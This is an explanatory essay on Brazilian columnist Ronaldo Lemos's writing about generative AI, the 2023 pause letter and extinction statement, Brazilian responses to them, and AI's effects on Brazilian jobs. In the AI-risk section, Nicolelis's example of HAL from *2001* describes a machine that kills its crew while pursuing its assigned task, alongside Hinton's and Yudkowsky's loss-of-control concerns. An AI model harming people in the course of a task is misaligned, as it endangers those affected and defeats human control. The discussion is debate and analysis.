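# Ronaldo Lemos's Folha de S.Paulo columns on generative AI and AI risk

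## The columnist, the columns and how to read them

Ronaldo Lemos is a Brazilian lawyer who writes a technology column for the daily newspaper Folha de S.Paulo. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he has used the column to discuss whether AI is intelligent or dangerous, how it affects work, how much power its makers should have, and how Brazil should govern it. He has experience with the last question because he helped create the country's best-known internet law.

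### The lawyer and his institute

That law is the Marco Civil da Internet of 2014, Brazil's law of internet rights. It covers freedom of speech, privacy, personal data and net neutrality, the rule that network operators treat all traffic alike. Accounts of his part in it differ. The World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Ronaldo Lemos*, credits him as a co-author, while the encyclopedia entry *Ronaldo Lemos* describes him as the law's creator and main advocate. His colleague Carlos Affonso Souza wrote in ITS Rio's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) that no one can claim authorship because many people contributed to the law, and said only that he and his colleagues were among its founders. Souza's account is probably the safest, since the text came out of a long public consultation. Lemos (2024) cited the law in *What is Brazil's Vision for Artificial Intelligence?* as proof that Brazil can involve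 its public in lawmaking, but did not mention his own role.

Lemos co-founded the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a research institute. Platform.coop's profile *Ronaldo Lemos* gives his title as chief science officer. Sérgio Branco heads the institute, and represents it as director-president in a 2026 agreement with Brazil's federal prosecution service, the MPF (2026). ITS Rio's mission page, *Keep the Internet Open*, describes the institute as a non-profit, independent organization that aims to help Brazil and the Global South respond to technology "creatively and appropriately".

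The institute's annual report names some of its backers. The Lemann Foundation asked it in 2015 to coordinate a plan for internet access in public schools, and the World Bank was a partner in work on a single login for public services. The amounts here come from the funders. Luminate's *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS) 2017 Grant* lists $575,000 for 2017 and another $900,000 for 2019. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro 2023* lists $167,900 for September 2023 to June 2025. These grants are not a full account of the institute's finances.

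The Rockefeller grant is the most relevant funding to keep in mind when reading the columns. Its stated purpose is to support a debate on "technodiversity", on the grounds that AI regulation and data protection often disregard local values. In April 2024, about six months into the grant, Lemos argued in Folha that Brazil should not copy the European Union's AI law. The similarity between the two positions is only weak evidence that the grant influenced him, since foundations tend to pick institutes that already share their views, and the mission page is consistent with that.

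According to his World Economic Forum profile, Lemos also sits on Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, and on Spotify's Safety Advisory Council, and is a partner in a law firm that specialises in technology. The profile is undated, so it can't be used to tell which columns he wrote while holding each seat. But when he writes about the power of technology companies, he is writing about a field he also works in.

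### The column

Lemos had the column by February 2017. In the author box beside Lemos (2017), *Velocidade com que consumimos informação começa a ficar lenta*, Folha described him as a lawyer and director of ITS Rio who writes on Mondays. Later copies are dated on other weekdays (a Sunday for a column from April 2021, a Tuesday for ITS Rio's English version of the April 2024 column), so any single date may be off by a day or so.

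The 2017 column is not about AI, but it is a fair example of how he writes one. He starts with an odd news item about the Fox channel, which had fit two and a half seasons of *The Walking Dead* into 24 hours by running the episodes 30% faster. He adds an app that speeds up podcasts and another that trains people to follow audiobooks at up to ten times normal speed, then cites research suggesting that speeds of up to 1.8 times don't harm learning. He closes with a joke that others may come to see people who still listen at normal speed as cognitive zombies.

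Four years later, *Existirá uma IA de fato inteligente?* (Lemos, 2021) moved from a philosopher's thought experiment to a language model and then to a series of open questions in about 3,400 characters, perhaps 550 words. The April 2024 column is about 600 words long in English. Unlike the two earlier texts, it ends with three one-line verdicts, headed "What's out", "What's in" and "What's next". Under "What's in", Lemos wrote "Countries that boldly chart their own course in AI regulation." The format is lively but leaves no room for conditions, so quoting only the last lines of such a column will make him sound surer than he was in the paragraphs above them.

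Lemos's readers are primarily Folha's subscribers. Ribeiro (2024), *Inteligência Artificial Generativa (IAG)*, an undergraduate thesis at the Federal University of Juiz de Fora, reports that Folha had about 797,000 paying subscribers in 2023, nearly all of them digital, while its Rio rival O Globo had about 400,700. The thesis takes these figures from Folha, which got them from Brazil's circulation auditor. It is not known how many subscribers read Lemos. He writes for those who know nothing about the subject, so he explains much of it by analogy. ITS Rio republishes some of the columns on its site, partly in English, with the Marco Civil translated as the "Civil Rights Framework".

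The columns are the main evidence for what Lemos thinks about AI. A 550-word column has room for one argument, so it shows what he thought worth arguing on one date, given that week's news, rather than a worked-out theory. In April 2024, for example, he wrote that Brazil had no need to rush its general AI law. His reason was that the country's electoral court had just dealt with deepfakes in that year's elections, which he considered the urgent part, and the rest could wait for a proper public debate. Without that reason, his position could be mistaken for a standing dislike of regulation.

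What Lemos leaves out is even harder to interpret. If he doesn't mention machines escaping human control in a column on lawmaking, the most likely explanation is that it was outside the column's topic.

Interviews and book chapters can fill gaps, but they need to be read with their genre in mind. Lemos (2023), *Carregando... a cultura digital entre as fronteiras da civilização*, is a chapter from mid-2023 in which he confesses that he is a week past his deadline without a line written. He turns for help to AI as a new kind of Santo Expedito, the saint Brazilians call on in urgent cases. The chapter is a guide for users, so its cheerful tone is little evidence of his views on catastrophe or corporate power.

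### A few terms

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound or code in answer to a request. Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The program then selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers makes the model better at following instructions.

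In the 2021 column, Lemos described GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as the most powerful "autocomplete" ever created. That is a roughly accurate description of the mechanism, but it leaves open how much a sufficiently good predictor can do, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term refers to different models as the technology improves. GPT-3 was at the frontier when Lemos wrote about it but fell behind long ago. Remarks he made about "AI" a few years apart may concern systems with very different abilities, and a change in his tone may simply reflect that difference.

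Two more terms help in telling whether he has changed his mind. Techno-optimism is the expectation that a technology will do more good than harm. A call for governance is a demand that someone set rules or build institutions. These answer separate questions, so a writer can consistently hold both positions, although people often treat them as opposite ends of one scale. For example, the invented sentence "AI tutors will help far more pupils than they hurt, and Congress should decide now who inspects them" combines an optimistic forecast with a demand for governance.

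Now suppose the writer publishes the first half in March and the second in June, as two columns. He has only changed the subject, but a reader who sees just the headlines will say he changed his mind and went from enthusiastic to worried. Showing a change of mind requires two different answers to the same question, such as a June column arguing that the tutors do more harm than good.

The distinction is also useful within governance, because a writer can oppose a particular bill and still call for rules. In April 2024, for example, Lemos objected to the bill before the Senate and asked for a broader process to produce a better one.

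### What the newspapers around him were printing

*Cobertura jornalística sobre Inteligência Artificial* (Essenfelder and Ranieri, 2026) comes closest to measuring how hopeful or gloomy the Brazilian press was about AI, which gives a standard for judging Lemos. The researchers collected 134 articles containing the phrase "inteligência artificial" from the print editions of Folha and O Globo in January 2024. They excluded those that mentioned it only in passing, which left 104 texts, 52 from each paper. They coded each one for genre, section, theme, sources and the value it placed on AI.

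Overall, 53% of the texts were neutral about AI, 25% positive and 22% negative, but the tone varied widely by subject. Articles on the economy leaned positive, with talk of efficiency and opportunity, while none on politics were positive and 13 were negative. Both papers showed this pattern within the same month, which is one more reason not to take the tone of a single Lemos column as his overall view of AI.

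The sample includes opinion pieces, which Essenfelder and Ranieri defined as editorials and signed argumentative texts by guests or specialists. That definition would include a column like Lemos's. In Folha, 60% of opinion pieces were negative about AI and none was positive, while 43% of news and feature articles were positive and 33% were negative. In O Globo, 82% of opinion pieces were neutral.

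That 60% supports only limited conclusions, because Essenfelder and Ranieri do not give the number of texts behind it. They also put opinion at a little over a third of the sample in their results but about a fifth in their discussion. By rough arithmetic, either share could mean only ten to fifteen opinion pieces in Folha, so the 60% may represent just six to nine articles. A weekly columnist could have written five of them at most, and the researchers give no results for individual writers. Some of the stories also came from the Davos forum, which was held that January. I think it is still fairly safe to say that Folha's opinion pages showed no open enthusiasm that month.

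They conclude more broadly that the coverage was superficial, largely because most texts cited only one or two sources, often quotations taken from other media, and seven cited none. That is a reasonable criticism of news reporting, but columnists seldom interview anyone. The source counts combine all genres, so the opinion pieces may account for some of the thin sourcing.

Ribeiro's thesis covers the two papers' websites over an earlier and more eventful period, from December 2022 to the end of June 2023. Her searches returned 113 results for Folha and 604 for O Globo. After removing duplicates, passing mentions, newsletters, blogs and opinion articles, she had 76 items from Folha and 72 from O Globo. Because she excluded opinion articles, her study leaves out Lemos's columns and can only describe the news around them.

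The two papers ran that news mainly in different sections, with Folha putting about 70% of its items under technology and O Globo putting 90% of its items under economy. Much of the material came from foreign outlets. Folha produced just over half of its items and took the rest from outlets such as the Financial Times and The New York Times, while Bloomberg alone supplied 37.5% of O Globo's.

Ribeiro then read 25 items from each paper closely and concluded that Folha was more critical than O Globo and paid more attention to bias, disinformation and the need for rules. Her count does not quite support the first conclusion, since she classed 14 of the Folha items as critical and 16 of O Globo's, a gap too small to rank the papers either way. Her conclusion about the topics Folha emphasized is more believable.

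The earliest Folha item in Ribeiro's sample is a Financial Times story of 19 December 2022 about students cheating with ChatGPT. Lemos had by then been writing about language models for at least twenty months; in April 2021 he reminded readers that he had already covered GPT-3. Ribeiro's search began only with ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether Lemos wrote about the subject before Folha's reporters did. But his first views on generative AI date from before the boom, when few of his readers could have tried such a system.

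## Machine intelligence and the 2023 warnings of catastrophe

On 25 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, Lemos asked in his column whether a truly intelligent AI would ever exist. He based the column on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980.

### The Chinese room

In Searle's version, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in his own language. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man finds the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the reply it prescribes and passes it back. If the rulebook is good enough, his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. A computer running a program does the same thing, so Searle concluded that running a program can't give a computer understanding either.

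Searle later set the reasoning out in steps:

1. A program is purely formal. It operates on symbols according to their shape (syntax).
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about something (semantics).
3. Syntax is not the same thing as semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for having a mind.

The room is meant to support step 3, and most critics dispute that step. Some reply that the man is only one component, and that the understanding, if there is any, belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and characters. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not know what he was saying. His critics think this only puts the whole system inside the man. Others say that symbols would acquire meaning if the computer had cameras and limbs to connect them with the world. Philosophers still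 disagree about all of this.

In Lemos's version of Searle's story, the room holds a person who speaks only Portuguese and a computer that can read and answer Chinese. The person shows the computer whatever comes in under the door and pushes its answers back out. This is easier to picture, but it leaves out a detail the argument depends on. Searle's man carries out the program himself, so his ignorance of Chinese is evidence about programs. The person in Lemos's room only passes messages, and not knowing Chinese is then no evidence about what the computer understands.

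Lemos also presented the Chinese room as one of the strongest arguments against the possibility of a "general" AI that would emulate the human brain. Searle's conclusion was narrower. He assumed from the start that the room answers perfectly, so his argument allows for a machine that is as capable as anyone fears but understands nothing.

Lemos then applied the argument to GPT-3. He said the model was excellent at syntax, which he defined as the relation of words to one another, but lacked semantics, the meaning words have for each of us. As an example of what it could do with syntax, he cited *Pharmako-AI*, a book K Allado-McDowell wrote with GPT-3. Allado-McDowell compared the process to gardening, in which the human plants some ideas, the model grows them, and the human then prunes them. Lemos liked the title because the Greek *phármakon* means both remedy and poison.

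Lemos ended the column by asking what would happen if the syntax became so good that people gave up on semantics altogether, and if algorithms with no idea what they are talking about began to govern us. He thought these questions might sound esoteric but were urgent, because AI systems were turning into new oracles. He asked only that people face the questions, not for a law or a halt to research.

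His worry depends partly on Searle being right, since a machine that understood would have some idea what it was talking about. But people can stop checking that an answer makes sense even if the machine does understand, so that part of the worry doesn't depend on the Chinese room argument.

### What the letter and the statement asked for

The pause letter came out on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety rules. The signatories did not ask anyone to switch off existing systems or stop AI research in general.

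News reports sometimes made the request sound bigger. Costa Jr's *Stop everything; artificial intelligence is out of control*, in The Rio Times, attributed its headline to Elon Musk, one of the signatories, and described the letter as a call to suspend the development of new systems.

According to El País (2023), the letter's signatories feared that AI would destroy jobs and spread disinformation. They also described a race between labs to build "digital minds" that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control.

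The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. The single-sentence statement reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. El País counted 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no request for a pause, a law or a new institution, so lab directors could sign it and keep training larger models.

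### Lemos in the same months

It is unclear what Lemos thought of the pause letter and the extinction statement. The closest text in time is Lemos (2023), a chapter in *A cultura digital entre as fronteiras da civilização* that he tried to hand over to GPT-4 in mid-2023. He mentions neither document in it, although he was testing GPT-4, the model that served as the pause letter's threshold.

The test mostly disappointed him. He asked for 20,000 characters and got about 3,000. When he asked for the rest, GPT-4 replied that it would expand the text but produced a different one of about the same length. By his own count, GPT-4 wrote 3,426 of the chapter's 21,712 characters and saved him only about 45 minutes.

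One passage did frighten him. Writing in his voice, GPT-4 described a boyhood spent with an MSX, a 1980s home computer, and Lemos had owned one as a boy in Araguari. He couldn't tell whether this was a guess or came from a forgotten interview in the training data, and he wondered whether the model held a "ghost biography" of every person. A guess seems most likely, since the MSX was popular in Brazil at the time and he had asked for a personal essay on digital culture. Either way, he feared how much a machine might know or infer about him, which is different from fearing a loss of control over it.

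Elsewhere in the chapter he returned, as a joke, to something close to his 2021 question. He predicted that machines would write most texts and that nobody would care any more which ones. He pictured AI systems corresponding with each other in our name while we walked the dog. In 2021 he had treated giving up on meaning as a possible loss, and here he joked about a similar surrender as if it were nearly certain. The two are only loosely comparable, because whether a person wrote a text and whether its writer understood it are separate questions.

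By April 2024, Lemos was writing that people agreed on the problems AI might bring and disagreed only about solutions. There was little agreement about the risk of extinction, so he probably meant the more ordinary harms that lawmakers were discussing. It is also unclear what he thinks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and of the safety incidents of 2025 and 2026.

### Danger without intelligence

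Other Brazilians answered the warnings directly. Folha interviewed the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis on 9 July 2023, and Valdemar Setzer, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, reproduced the interview with his own objections in *Comentários a uma entrevista de Miguel Nicolelis* (2023).

Two of the interviewer's questions were about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that May to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had told El País that AI would surpass human intelligence in five to twenty years. He argued that evolution gave people built-in goals, such as avoiding injury and finding food, but that the machines we build have none of their own. For him, the big question was whether we could make sure they had goals that benefit us.

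Nicolelis dismissed Hinton's claims about machine intelligence as absurd, the kind of thing technology's "marketeers" say without proof. He thinks intelligence emerges when organisms interact with their surroundings and each other, and that it exists to keep them alive in a changing world. He considers much of it, including intuition and the sense of beauty, impossible to compute. He said a chess program beats the world champion because chess has fixed rules, but that it wouldn't survive a match night at the Palmeiras football stadium.

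The interviewer then asked whether he agreed that AI put the species at risk. Nicolelis called the risks "tremendous". He gave the example of HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL's job was to bring a crew to its destination, but nobody had told it not to kill them. He said that people who give a machine a task can't spell out every restriction that evolution has made obvious to humans.

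This is very close to Hinton's worry. The two men disagree about whether the machine is intelligent, but both expect trouble from a system that pursues a goal without sharing the human background that makes the goal sensible. The same reasoning fills a gap in Lemos's column. A machine that doesn't understand its instructions can still be dangerous, and its lack of understanding may be why it carries them out so badly.

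Nicolelis's remedy was human supervision. Setzer agreed, and wanted a person to check any computed result that affects people before anyone acts on it. But he also saw that doctors who rely on diagnostic software may lose the ability to make a diagnosis themselves, and then they can no longer check the software. This is a practical version of Lemos's fear about oracles. Supervision also requires someone who can keep up with the machine, and Nicolelis did not say what should happen when nobody can.

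Setzer and Nicolelis were both very sure about what computers will never do. Setzer's confidence depends partly on his belief that the brain does not produce thought, which few neuroscientists would accept. He also admitted that around 2013 no computer scientist would have thought programs could write as well as ChatGPT does, which is a good reason to distrust predictions of this kind, including his own. Nicolelis has not softened his view, and according to Rohe's *Superinteligência artificial e o futuro da humanidade*, he calls AI one of humanity's greatest hoaxes.

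An article in the Brazilian journal poliTICS, published in English by the international digital rights network APC, discussed the extinction statement in terms of harms that were already visible. Its main examples are racist and sexist associations in language models, the models' energy use, and film studios copying actors' performances without permission. It also quotes the communication scholar Eugênio Bucci, who took extinction seriously but imagined a slower route to it. He argued that law, medicine, science and religion all work through language, so a machine that masters language takes over the rules by which people live. People would then become irrelevant, which would eventually lead to their extinction unless there was democratic intervention.

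Bucci's argument begins about where Lemos's column ended, with fluent machines replacing people who understand. Its last step, to human extinction, is weak, because institutions could hand much of their work to machines, and be far worse for it, without anyone dying out. The journal also expressed some hope about software that detects machine-written text, citing a claimed accuracy of 96% or better for the program GPTZero. Lemos, writing at about the same time, expected people to stop caring whether a machine had written a text.

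### Six months, and who would obey

Even people who accepted the danger could doubt that a pause would work. The day after the letter appeared, Romani (2023) asked Brazilian academics about the proposal for the newspaper O Estado de S. Paulo, and they expected little from it. Reinaldo Bianchi of the FEI university centre pointed out that nobody had paused the development of nuclear weapons. He expected companies and countries to continue because AI brought profit and each feared that a rival would get there first. Anderson Soares of the Federal University of Goiás doubted that China would stop, because it had a national plan to become an AI power by 2030.

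The nuclear comparison is less one-sided than Bianchi made it sound. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, and the halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed. So rivals can pause, at least for a while, when each can check on the others. The signatories had asked for a verifiable pause, but six months was very little time to agree on how to verify one, and the labs never paused.

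Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has worked on AI safety since 2001, made the opposite objection. He thought the letter understated the danger and that human extinction was the "most obvious" outcome in the circumstances (Nakagawa, 2023). He wanted everything shut down. If he is right about the danger, a six-month pause is far too short. But the academics' doubts about compliance apply even more strongly to his proposal, since it would require companies and governments to give up much more.

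### Who gains from a warning

The warnings also came from people with money at stake. Costa Jr named Musk among the biggest funders of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Musk co-founded OpenAI, the company with the most to lose from a halt at GPT-4, and he launched a competing AI company in July 2023.

The poliTICS article calls it a "curious contradiction" that venture investors put $11 billion into AI start-ups in May 2023, 86% more than a year earlier, while the people behind ChatGPT were signing a warning about extinction. One less flattering explanation, which Nicolelis hinted at when he spoke of marketeers, is that saying a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful and therefore worth buying.

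That may explain why some executives signed, but it has little bearing on whether they were right. It also fits Hinton badly, since he gave up a post at Google to warn people. The executives' later actions are a better test of them, and their companies went on building more powerful systems.

### Turing's demon

The Brazilian text closest to Lemos's column appeared in Folha five years later, in April 2026. Tatiana Roque, a historian of science who teaches mathematics at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, went back to the mathematician Alan Turing in *'Hype da IA' não pode rebaixar o pensamento humano* (Roque, 2026).

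In 1950 Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether they can pass for human in conversation. He predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Roque takes this to mean that people would stop asking what thinking is, and says this is now happening. She calls this Turing's demon, an evil genius that leads us to judge our own intelligence by what machines can do. When a lorry drives itself, we call it a feat of artificial intelligence, although until recently we didn't think of driving as an intelligent activity.

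Turing predicted a change in how people talk, and Roque reads much more into his prediction than he wrote. But her observation about the present doesn't depend on Turing, and it nearly answers Lemos's question about what would happen if people gave up on meaning. She thinks they are already doing so.

Unlike him, she offers a test. She wrote that AI was very good at solving problems but still far from inventing worthwhile ones, which is what professional mathematicians do. A test is more useful than a general appeal to the human mind, but it also makes her case riskier, because a later system might pass. Searle's argument avoids that risk because he assumed from the start that the machine would perform perfectly.

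Roque also warned of "great catastrophes", which she traced to hubris, the overconfidence of people who credit their successes entirely to their own genius. She proposed redirecting AI towards the common good, but thought the hype hindered frank discussion of the consequences and weakened the political action needed to change AI's course.

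## Jobs, skills and Brazil's economy

Roque's self-driving lorry also raises the question of what happens to the driver. Lemos gave his views on AI and work in a 2021 interview and returned to the subject more lightly in his 2023 chapter on GPT-4. It is unclear how much of this he has repeated in Folha since ChatGPT appeared, so neither can substitute for the columns.

In 2021 Lemos talked mainly about lost jobs and which countries would lose them, while in 2023 he wrote mostly about tasks and the time he hoped to save. People who say that AI "takes jobs" can mean several things. If a bank uses software to draft its letters, it has automated a task, and the clerk who wrote them may move to other work. If the bank dismisses her, it has eliminated a job. If she stays and serves twice as many customers, she has become more productive, whether or not her pay rises. If the bank pays a foreign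 software company the money it used to pay a clerk in Recife, income has left Brazil. One purchase can have all of these effects, but evidence that AI performs tasks doesn't show that jobs have disappeared or that income has moved abroad.

### The 2021 interview

Lemos gave the interview to UM BRASIL, a series produced by the São Paulo trade federation FecomercioSP. The think tank Instituto Millenium reprinted an account of the interview, crediting it to the financial news site InfoMoney and dating it 29 June 2021. Lemos spoke about the pandemic, so the interview took place between early 2020 and that date, at least 17 months before ChatGPT's release.

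Lemos said that machines were replacing cognitive as well as manual work, which put intellectual and creative professions at risk. He said AI would eliminate jobs in Latin America before the United States or Europe, and he saw this already happening in Brazil's deindustrialisation. Rich countries, he argued, had plans for automation that included school reform, training in new skills and a safety net for people changing careers, while Brazil had a "gigantic" educational deficit and no national AI plan. He therefore expected the impact in Brazil to come sooner, go deeper and be harder to deal with.

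The weak point is the inference that lacking a plan means losing jobs sooner. A plan helps people who have lost their jobs, but it has little influence on when employers automate. Employers automate when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker, and since Brazilian wages are low, cost alone would suggest that American and European jobs go first. The lack of a plan is a much better reason to expect a harsher impact than an earlier one. For example, more than a third of Brazil's workers are in informal jobs and have no unemployment insurance if AI replaces them.

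Deindustrialisation is also poor evidence for his claim. Manufacturing's share of the Brazilian economy had been falling since the 1980s, and economists usually attribute the decline to factors such as foreign competition and the exchange rate. The lost factory jobs were mostly manual, so their loss is weak evidence about cognitive work.

His prediction would be more plausible for jobs that are in poor countries only because labour is cheap there. If a company in Chicago replaces its call centre in Manila with software, the Philippines loses the jobs and the income. But most Brazilian call centres serve Brazilians in Portuguese, so Brazil is less exposed to such losses than the Philippines.

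The claim that Brazil had no plan also needs a date, because the science ministry published an AI strategy in April 2021. Lemos either made the claim before then or didn't think the strategy amounted to a plan. The government presented a fuller plan, with money for industrial policy, in July 2024.

### GPT-4 as an assistant

In the 2023 chapter, Lemos tried to automate some of his own cognitive work. He was paying OpenAI $20 a month for GPT-4 and hoped it would save him up to six hours of writing.

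Most of Lemos's instructions to GPT-4 came from an email that Luiza, a production manager at the Roberto Marinho Foundation, had sent him more than two months earlier. She had asked for a personal point of view, a colloquial tone that non-specialists could follow, and sources for any data. Lemos pasted in her request and praised it as practically a lesson in writing a prompt, because GPT-4 does better when users specify exactly what they want. He added that she could also have given the model a role, such as a comedian or a winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature.

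Besides giving short answers, GPT-4 had a problem with facts. It illustrated the chapter with the story of Márcia, a fashion blogger from a small town in Minas Gerais, and wrote in a closing note that she was fictional. It also listed reports by the World Health Organization and UNESCO as references. Lemos knew that language models invent facts and whole bibliographies, but he didn't check these two references because he was trying to save time. He asked any reader who looked them up to message him on Instagram.

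He considered getting around the length limit by asking GPT-4 for seven pieces of about 3,000 characters each and joining them. But he would then have had to revise GPT-4's text, and he decided it might be easier to write the chapter himself.

His estimate of 45 minutes saved is plausible. At the pace he had expected, GPT-4's share of the chapter would have taken him about an hour to write, and some of that saving went to writing prompts. But the estimate leaves out the time needed for the checking he skipped. It is also one person's guess about one text. Later models can produce a chapter of that length in one go, though someone still has to find their errors.

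Before turning to GPT-4 in the chapter, Lemos imagined the same commission in 2028. Authors only have to enter a few parameters, so the publisher gives them two or three days instead of two months and keeps part of the time saved for itself. Next, it asks "GPT-31" directly for a Ronaldo Lemos chapter and needs only his permission. The software now does the whole job instead of helping with it, and Lemos suggests in passing that people might receive a universal basic income to make up for lost work. He wrote this as comedy, but it is the closest the chapter comes to the interview's warning.

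Lemos called prompt engineering one of the main professions to emerge from language models and cited reports that it paid around $200,000 a year in the United States. He also mentioned a common prediction that programmers would lose work because AI would let almost anyone write software, but did not say whether he agreed. The job title of prompt engineer has since become less common, partly because newer models handle vague requests better, so a Brazilian training programme built around it in 2023 would now be outdated.

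### What exposure measures

Many estimates of AI's effect on work measure exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work generative AI could do or help with. Daniel Duque's paper for the economics institute FGV IBRE, *Inteligência artificial generativa e mercado de trabalho no Brasil*, cites an estimate by three other economists that almost 30 million Brazilians, 29.6% of workers, were in occupations with some exposure in the third quarter of 2025. About 5.2 million of them, or 5% of workers, were in the most exposed group. Exposure was higher among women, young people and the better educated, in the Southeast, and in services, particularly finance and information and communication.

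The estimate uses an index from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The ILO scores each of an occupation's tasks by how far generative AI could do it, then sorts occupations by their average score and by how much the scores vary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data-entry clerk's four tasks score 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, while a nursery teacher's score 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0. The clerk's average is 0.75 with little variation, so AI could do most of the job. The teacher's average is 0.4 with wide variation, because AI could write the reports to parents but couldn't look after the children.

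The index measures what the technology could do, so a high score doesn't mean that employers are using it or that anyone has lost a job. Employers that do use it may keep the worker and change the job, or find that lower prices bring in enough customers to keep everyone busy. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) separates exposed workers whom AI would mostly help from those it could more easily replace. It estimates, in figures Duque also cites, that about 20% of Brazilian workers are highly exposed and hard for AI to complement, while slightly more are highly exposed but well placed to benefit. Duque warns that exposure is not the same as actual impact, although his paper's summary describes AI as affecting 30 million workers.

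The difference is large in the ILO's figures. *Inteligência Artificial e seu impacto no mercado de trabalho* (Nazareno, Garnitskiy and Lima, 2025), a study by three legislative advisers to Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, summarised the ILO's 2023 report. Among clerical workers, 24% of tasks were highly exposed and another 58% moderately exposed. None of the other eight occupational groups had more than 4% of tasks highly exposed. For countries at Brazil's income level, the ILO estimated that AI could automate 2.5% of jobs, which would be about 2.5 million in Brazil today. It was unsure about the effect on roughly another 18%. A later ILO study, which Correio Braziliense (2025) reported, estimated that 26% to 38% of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean were exposed but only 2% to 5% were at risk of full automation.

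The lists of occupations are also open to doubt. The advisers' summary puts authors and application developers among the professionals whose tasks AI could most easily automate, but puts software developers, who do much the same work as application developers, among those it would mostly help.

### Young workers after ChatGPT

Duque looked for actual losses as well as exposure, using Brazil's quarterly household survey from the start of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025. He couldn't simply compare people by their current occupation, because anyone AI had already pushed out of an exposed occupation would no longer count as exposed.

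He therefore fixed exposure at the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT. From age, sex, schooling, race, state and urban or rural residence, he estimated each person's probability of working in a highly exposed occupation at that time. He then fitted an equation for each of three age groups, which in simplified form is:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha + \sum_{\tau \neq \tau_0} \beta_\tau \,(E_i \times \mathbf{1}[t=\tau]) + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

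Y is 1 if person i has a job in quarter t and 0 if not. In a second version, Y is the logarithm of the person's real pay. E is the predicted exposure, and 1[t=τ] is 1 in quarter τ and 0 in all others. Each β measures how much the gap in employment or pay between more and less exposed people has changed since the base quarter τ₀, after accounting for the controls.

The coefficients for both employment and pay became more and more negative through 2024 and 2025 for people aged 18 to 29. They stayed near zero for most of the period for those aged 30 to 44 and 45 to 59, though pay has recently begun to fall in these older groups too. Duque thinks AI may be taking over the routine tasks that companies used to give beginners.

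This decline is relative, so exposed young people may have gained jobs more slowly than others rather than lost them. Brazil's unemployment rate was 5.8% in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest since the current series began in 2012, and Duque doesn't claim a general collapse in employment.

His method also has a serious weakness. To remove trends that began before ChatGPT, he fits a straight line to the earlier quarters and subtracts its continuation from the later results. He has only three quarters of data from before ChatGPT and extends the line almost three years beyond them, so a small error in its slope becomes a large one by 2025. Predicted exposure also depends on a person's background. If more educated young people in cities stayed at university after 2022, for example, their absence from work could look like an effect of AI. Duque's results are a reason to watch young workers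 closely, but they don't prove that AI has reduced their employment.

Such losses could occur even if productivity rises. Nazareno and colleagues describe a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and others in which workers received an AI chat assistant in stages. Less experienced workers solved more problems per hour and gave better answers, while the most experienced became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Employers could respond by hiring more beginners, since each is now worth more to them, or by hiring fewer, since each can do more work. Duque's results fit better with employers hiring fewer.

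### Who loses first

Lemos was right to warn about AI's effect on cognitive work, and he did so before most people had used a chatbot. The clerks and authors in the ILO's figures work mainly with words and numbers.

The evidence on geography goes against him. According to the ILO's 2023 report, AI could automate 5.5% of jobs in rich countries, where more people work in offices, and 0.5% in the poorest, with Brazil in between. Brazil's young workers don't seem to have been the first to suffer either. In August 2025, Stanford economists reported a similar relative fall in employment among young Americans in exposed occupations, beginning in late 2022.

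In the interview, Lemos also feared that remote work would split society into two classes, one that "takes off and becomes a spaceship" and one that stays on the ground. Generative AI doesn't fit this division well, because the educated service workers he placed in the first class are among the most exposed to it. Duque's results suggest a division by age within that class, with established workers mostly secure and younger people finding it harder to enter.

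This complicates the case for education as a remedy. More schooling would move Brazilians into the kind of office work that AI does best, although it could also prepare them for jobs in which AI helps workers. Economists disagree about which effect will be larger. Nazareno and colleagues cite some who expect the best educated to gain most. Others they cite, including David Autor, think AI could let less qualified people do some of the work of doctors, lawyers and programmers. That might rebuild the middle class, as Autor hopes, but it could also lower specialists' pay even if no jobs are lost.

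Duque recommends short retraining courses, skills certificates and protection for people between jobs, much like the plans Lemos attributed to rich countries. He also wants workers to be able to contest automated decisions. But courses may not replace what people learn in a first job. Lemos could judge GPT-4's draft because he had been writing for years. If employers give first drafts to machines, fewer beginners will get the practice they need to check those drafts.

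## The power of AI companies and the rules Brazil should write

When a Brazilian bank buys foreign software to do a clerk's work, the price depends on how many companies sell it, so a company with no serious rival has power over the market. A company can also have power over a country, if courts and hospitals there can't work without its models or data centres. And companies can influence the laws meant to restrain them.

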